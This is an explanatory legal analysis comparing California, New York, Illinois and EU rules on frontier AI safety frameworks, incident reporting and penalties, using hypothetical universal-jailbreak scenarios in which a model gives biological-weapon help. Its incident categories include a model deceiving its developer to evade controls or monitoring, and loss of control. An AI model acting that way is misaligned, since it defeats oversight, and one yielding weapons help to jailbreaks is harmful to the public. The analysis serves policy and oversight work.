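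California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), archived in full as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The table compares it with the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and with the EU rules, including the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The EU fine amount comes from RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance blog.

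| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Who needs a framework | Developers with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Same | Signatories of the Code whose models pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Who sees it | The public, with redactions | Same | The regulator in full, and the public in summary where necessary |
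| Size of harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Same | Large-scale harm, with no number |
| Main reportable incident | Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Same | Death, or serious harm to health, property or infrastructure, among others |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
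| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million |

### California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill the year before, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Developers based elsewhere must also comply if people in California can use their models. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold so far. Moonshot appears to have no framework, and would need one only if it had trained a model above that threshold and its group's revenue was high enough.

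SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its framework, comply with it and review it every year. The framework must describe how the developer sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside testers and responds to incidents. The law sets no minimum standard for any of these, so the developer still decides how well its safeguards must resist jailbreaks.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that causes harm of the size shown in the table. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with making or releasing a CBRN weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

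Information does not count if people can find it in a "substantially similar form" outside foundation models, which include the models behind chatbots. A developer therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's chatbot gives it too. This rule is stricter than the new scales for cyber jailbreaks, on which a jailbreak can score zero because other models already provide the same help.

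A developer has to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- People lose control of a model, and it causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

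Smaller developers of frontier models must also report these incidents, but the penalties apply only to large developers. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for a penalty.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendment brought the act closer to SB 53. The act now defines a large developer by revenue instead of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

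New York defines catastrophic risk and critical safety incident almost exactly as California does, but its 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, even if it is not yet certain. New York also requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, whereas California requires it to describe only how the developer "approaches" each one. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can add reporting requirements by regulation.

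### The European Union

The EU's computing threshold is a tenth of the American one, and the EU sets no minimum revenue. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Obligations Under AI Act* notes that the threshold is under review. A developer can comply with the AI Act without signing the Code, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, but must then show in another way that it meets the same obligations.

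Signatories to the Code must assess CBRN risks, including whether a model significantly lowers the barriers for attackers. They must define measurable risk tiers and put in place safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The Code names jailbreaking as an example of such pressure, but doesn't specify what success rate or how many hours of red-teaming would meet the standard.

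The AI Act's definition of a serious incident, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, requires actual harm, but the harm can be much smaller than in California. One person's death or serious harm to one person's health is enough, and the model's involvement may be direct or indirect. Under the Code, a developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for serious harm to health. These periods begin when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report.

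Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* finds that the Code leaves the reporting criteria open and gives developers some leeway. The European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents (2025) does not settle those criteria, because it covers high-risk AI systems and not the separate duty for general-purpose models.

### A jailbreak that has hurt nobody

Suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak that gets a large developer's released model to give detailed help with a known biological weapon across dozens of requests. The researcher tells only the developer, and nobody has acted on the answers.

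In California, the researcher's jailbreak is not a critical safety incident. Nobody took or altered the weights, and nobody lost control of the model. The law covers a model that deceives its developer, but here the researcher deceived the model. The remaining category is harm from a catastrophic risk, and no harm has occurred. The 24-hour rule does not apply either, because it covers only critical safety incidents that pose an imminent danger. The same is true in New York, unless the new office adds a rule about serious jailbreaks.

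The developer still has other duties in both states. If it promised in its framework to investigate jailbreaks or fix them by a deadline, it must do so. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. A company that knew about the jailbreak and then announced that no universal jailbreak existed could face a penalty for the announcement. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. This exemption would probably have covered Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which missed the gap on the company's contractor platforms because Anthropic did not yet know about it.

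In the EU, the jailbreak is not a serious incident, but the developer should probably still tell the regulator about it. Before releasing a model, a signatory sends the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a Model Report explaining why the risks are acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this explanation has been "materially undermined". If the developer released the model because its safeguards kept attackers from getting help with biological weapons, a universal jailbreak undermines the explanation, and the developer must repeat the full risk assessment.

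The Code lists a "near miss", a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not, as one possible reason for an update. Near misses are only examples of what can undermine the case for release, so a developer would not remove the duty to update by successfully arguing that a jailbreak known only to a well-meaning researcher never came close to hurting anyone.

The weakness of this route is that it can be slow. The developer has to finish the update within a "reasonable amount of time" and give it to the AI Office within five business days of approving it internally. A company that spent two months on the assessment might still comply, and the jailbreak could keep working throughout.

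If the new assessment finds the risk unacceptable, the signatory must restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary". None of the five developers' frameworks has such a condition for a jailbreak found after release. However, the signatory judges acceptability by its own criteria, which must already include a safety margin for bypassed safeguards. It could therefore argue that its margin already covered the jailbreak.

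The Code also gives some researchers more freedom to publish than the secrecy agreements in developers' bounty programmes do. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their models and may not retaliate against them for publishing findings, provided the evaluators follow certain rules. A developer can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. A working biological jailbreak could well be such a case. These protections cover evaluators the developer has admitted, and may not cover other researchers who test the public product.

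### A user acts on the answers

Suppose a user finds the same jailbreak, follows the model's instructions and seriously injures three people. In the EU, the developer must report this within 15 days of learning that its model was involved, or within 10 if one of the victims dies. The first report must cover the harm, the chain of events and the developer's response. The developer must also analyse the root cause, including what the user typed and how the safeguards failed. It must send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

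In California and New York, the developer probably does not have to report an attack with three victims. The duty covers harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The simplest reading is that the risk materialises only when that many people are hurt. The definitions of incidents involving stolen weights or loss of control support this reading, because they refer to death or bodily injury without a minimum number of victims, and legislators could have defined weapons incidents the same way.

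The incident may still need to be reported. The jailbreak created a risk of mass casualties, which arguably materialised when an attacker used the weapon, even though fewer people were hurt than might have been. Courts must also interpret SB 53 liberally to serve its purposes, one of which is to alert the government to new dangers early. A cautious developer would file a report, since SB 53 has no penalty for reporting an incident that turns out not to qualify. If the attacker is still at large and may strike again, following the 24-hour rule would be safer still.

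If the same attack seriously injures 60 people, the developer almost certainly has to report it in both states. It has 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or 24 hours in either state if more people are in imminent danger. But it could dispute whether the model gave expert-level help, whether that help materially contributed to the attack, and whether the information was already public. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made similar arguments about the biological answers that scientists showed to The New York Times. A protocol pieced together by a model from 20 papers may contain only public facts, but those papers probably do not present it in a "substantially similar form". The EU's definition of a serious incident has no exception for public information.

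The American definitions also depend on the type of weapon. If a chatbot helped someone build a conventional bomb that killed 60 people, the attack would not qualify, because the definitions cover weapons help only for CBRN weapons and a person, not the model, carried out the attack. The EU would require a report after a single death, whatever the weapon. None of the incident rules would have required OpenAI to contact the police about the ChatGPT user who wrote about killing their parents unless someone had been hurt, and even two murders would have been far below the American threshold.

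The developer of an open-weight model has no record of users' conversations, so it might learn of an attack only from the news. Signatories of the Code must therefore look for incidents in police reports, the press, social media and research papers.

### How a promise becomes enforceable

SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework and makes failure to do so a violation in itself. If a company promises in its framework to block every confirmed universal jailbreak within three days but takes nine to block one, California's Attorney General could seek a penalty even if nobody misused the model in the meantime. The Attorney General would have to prove only that the company made the promise and missed the deadline.

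If the framework instead promised to respond "as appropriate", the same delay would be much harder to punish. Both frameworks could satisfy SB 53, but the company that commits to a specific deadline makes the more useful promise and takes the greater legal risk. A lawyer would therefore have good reason to advise either company against including one.

xAI's old numerical limit on restricted biology and chemistry answers shows how easily a developer can do this. If the framework of 30 December 2025 was the one that xAI had to follow under SB 53, the limit became enforceable two days later, but xAI dropped it in June 2026. A developer that makes a material change has to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but it does not need the state's approval. xAI may have had other reasons for the change, so the timing does not prove that the law caused it.

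Developers can also put their legal commitments in a separate document. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework summarises its incident response plan, but most of the company's detailed safeguard requirements remain in the older Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI broke one of those requirements, California might first have to show that the older document was part of the framework the company must follow.

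The pressure on developers to write vague frameworks has limits. New York requires detail, which should make an empty description harder to defend, and the EU goes further by requiring measurable tiers. Developers also want credit from customers and governments for strong promises. In addition, American penalties are small. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum for one violation is $1 million (0.005% of revenue), while a 3% fine in the EU would be $600 million. A penalty as small as California's gives a company little reason either to weaken a promise it values or to keep one that has become expensive.

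Legislators could reduce the problem by requiring each framework to include a deadline for confirming and fixing serious jailbreaks, while letting the developer decide how long it is. Some companies would choose long deadlines, but the public could compare them and see which companies missed their own.

### Enforcement so far

California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI is the closest case to date. The complaint alleges that the company misled the public, which resembles a breach of SB 53's ban on misleading statements. But the case must rest at least partly on other law, because the complaint seeks abatement and an injunction as well as civil penalties, and SB 53's enforcement section provides only for penalties. The case is also unlikely to settle how a court would treat a user's jailbreak under a published framework, because it concerns experimental models, not released ones.

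New York cannot enforce its law before January 2027. The European Commission has been able to demand information, access models and order recalls only since August 2026.

Outsiders will find it hard to tell how often developers report incidents. California exempts the reports from its public records law, and its emergency services office will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. Employees may be a better source of evidence that a developer has broken its commitments. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General that their company has violated the law, including by failing to follow its own framework.

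### What Illinois adds

Illinois will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits under SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as modelled largely on the California and New York laws, with the audits as the main addition. The Illinois reporting deadlines of 72 and 24 hours match New York's, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

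The audits begin in 2028. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that auditors must have expertise in the safety of frontier models and no financial conflicts of interest. They will examine the developer's internal controls and assess whether the developer substantially complies with the act. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the report.

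An auditor with access to internal records could discover that a company had failed to act on a jailbreak report for months, which outsiders can rarely establish. For example, an auditor could ask who at xAI read Barton-Cooper's 2025 email about a chemical-weapons jailbreak and what they did about it. But if the company's safety framework sets no deadline for a response, the auditor may have no clear basis for calling the delay a violation.
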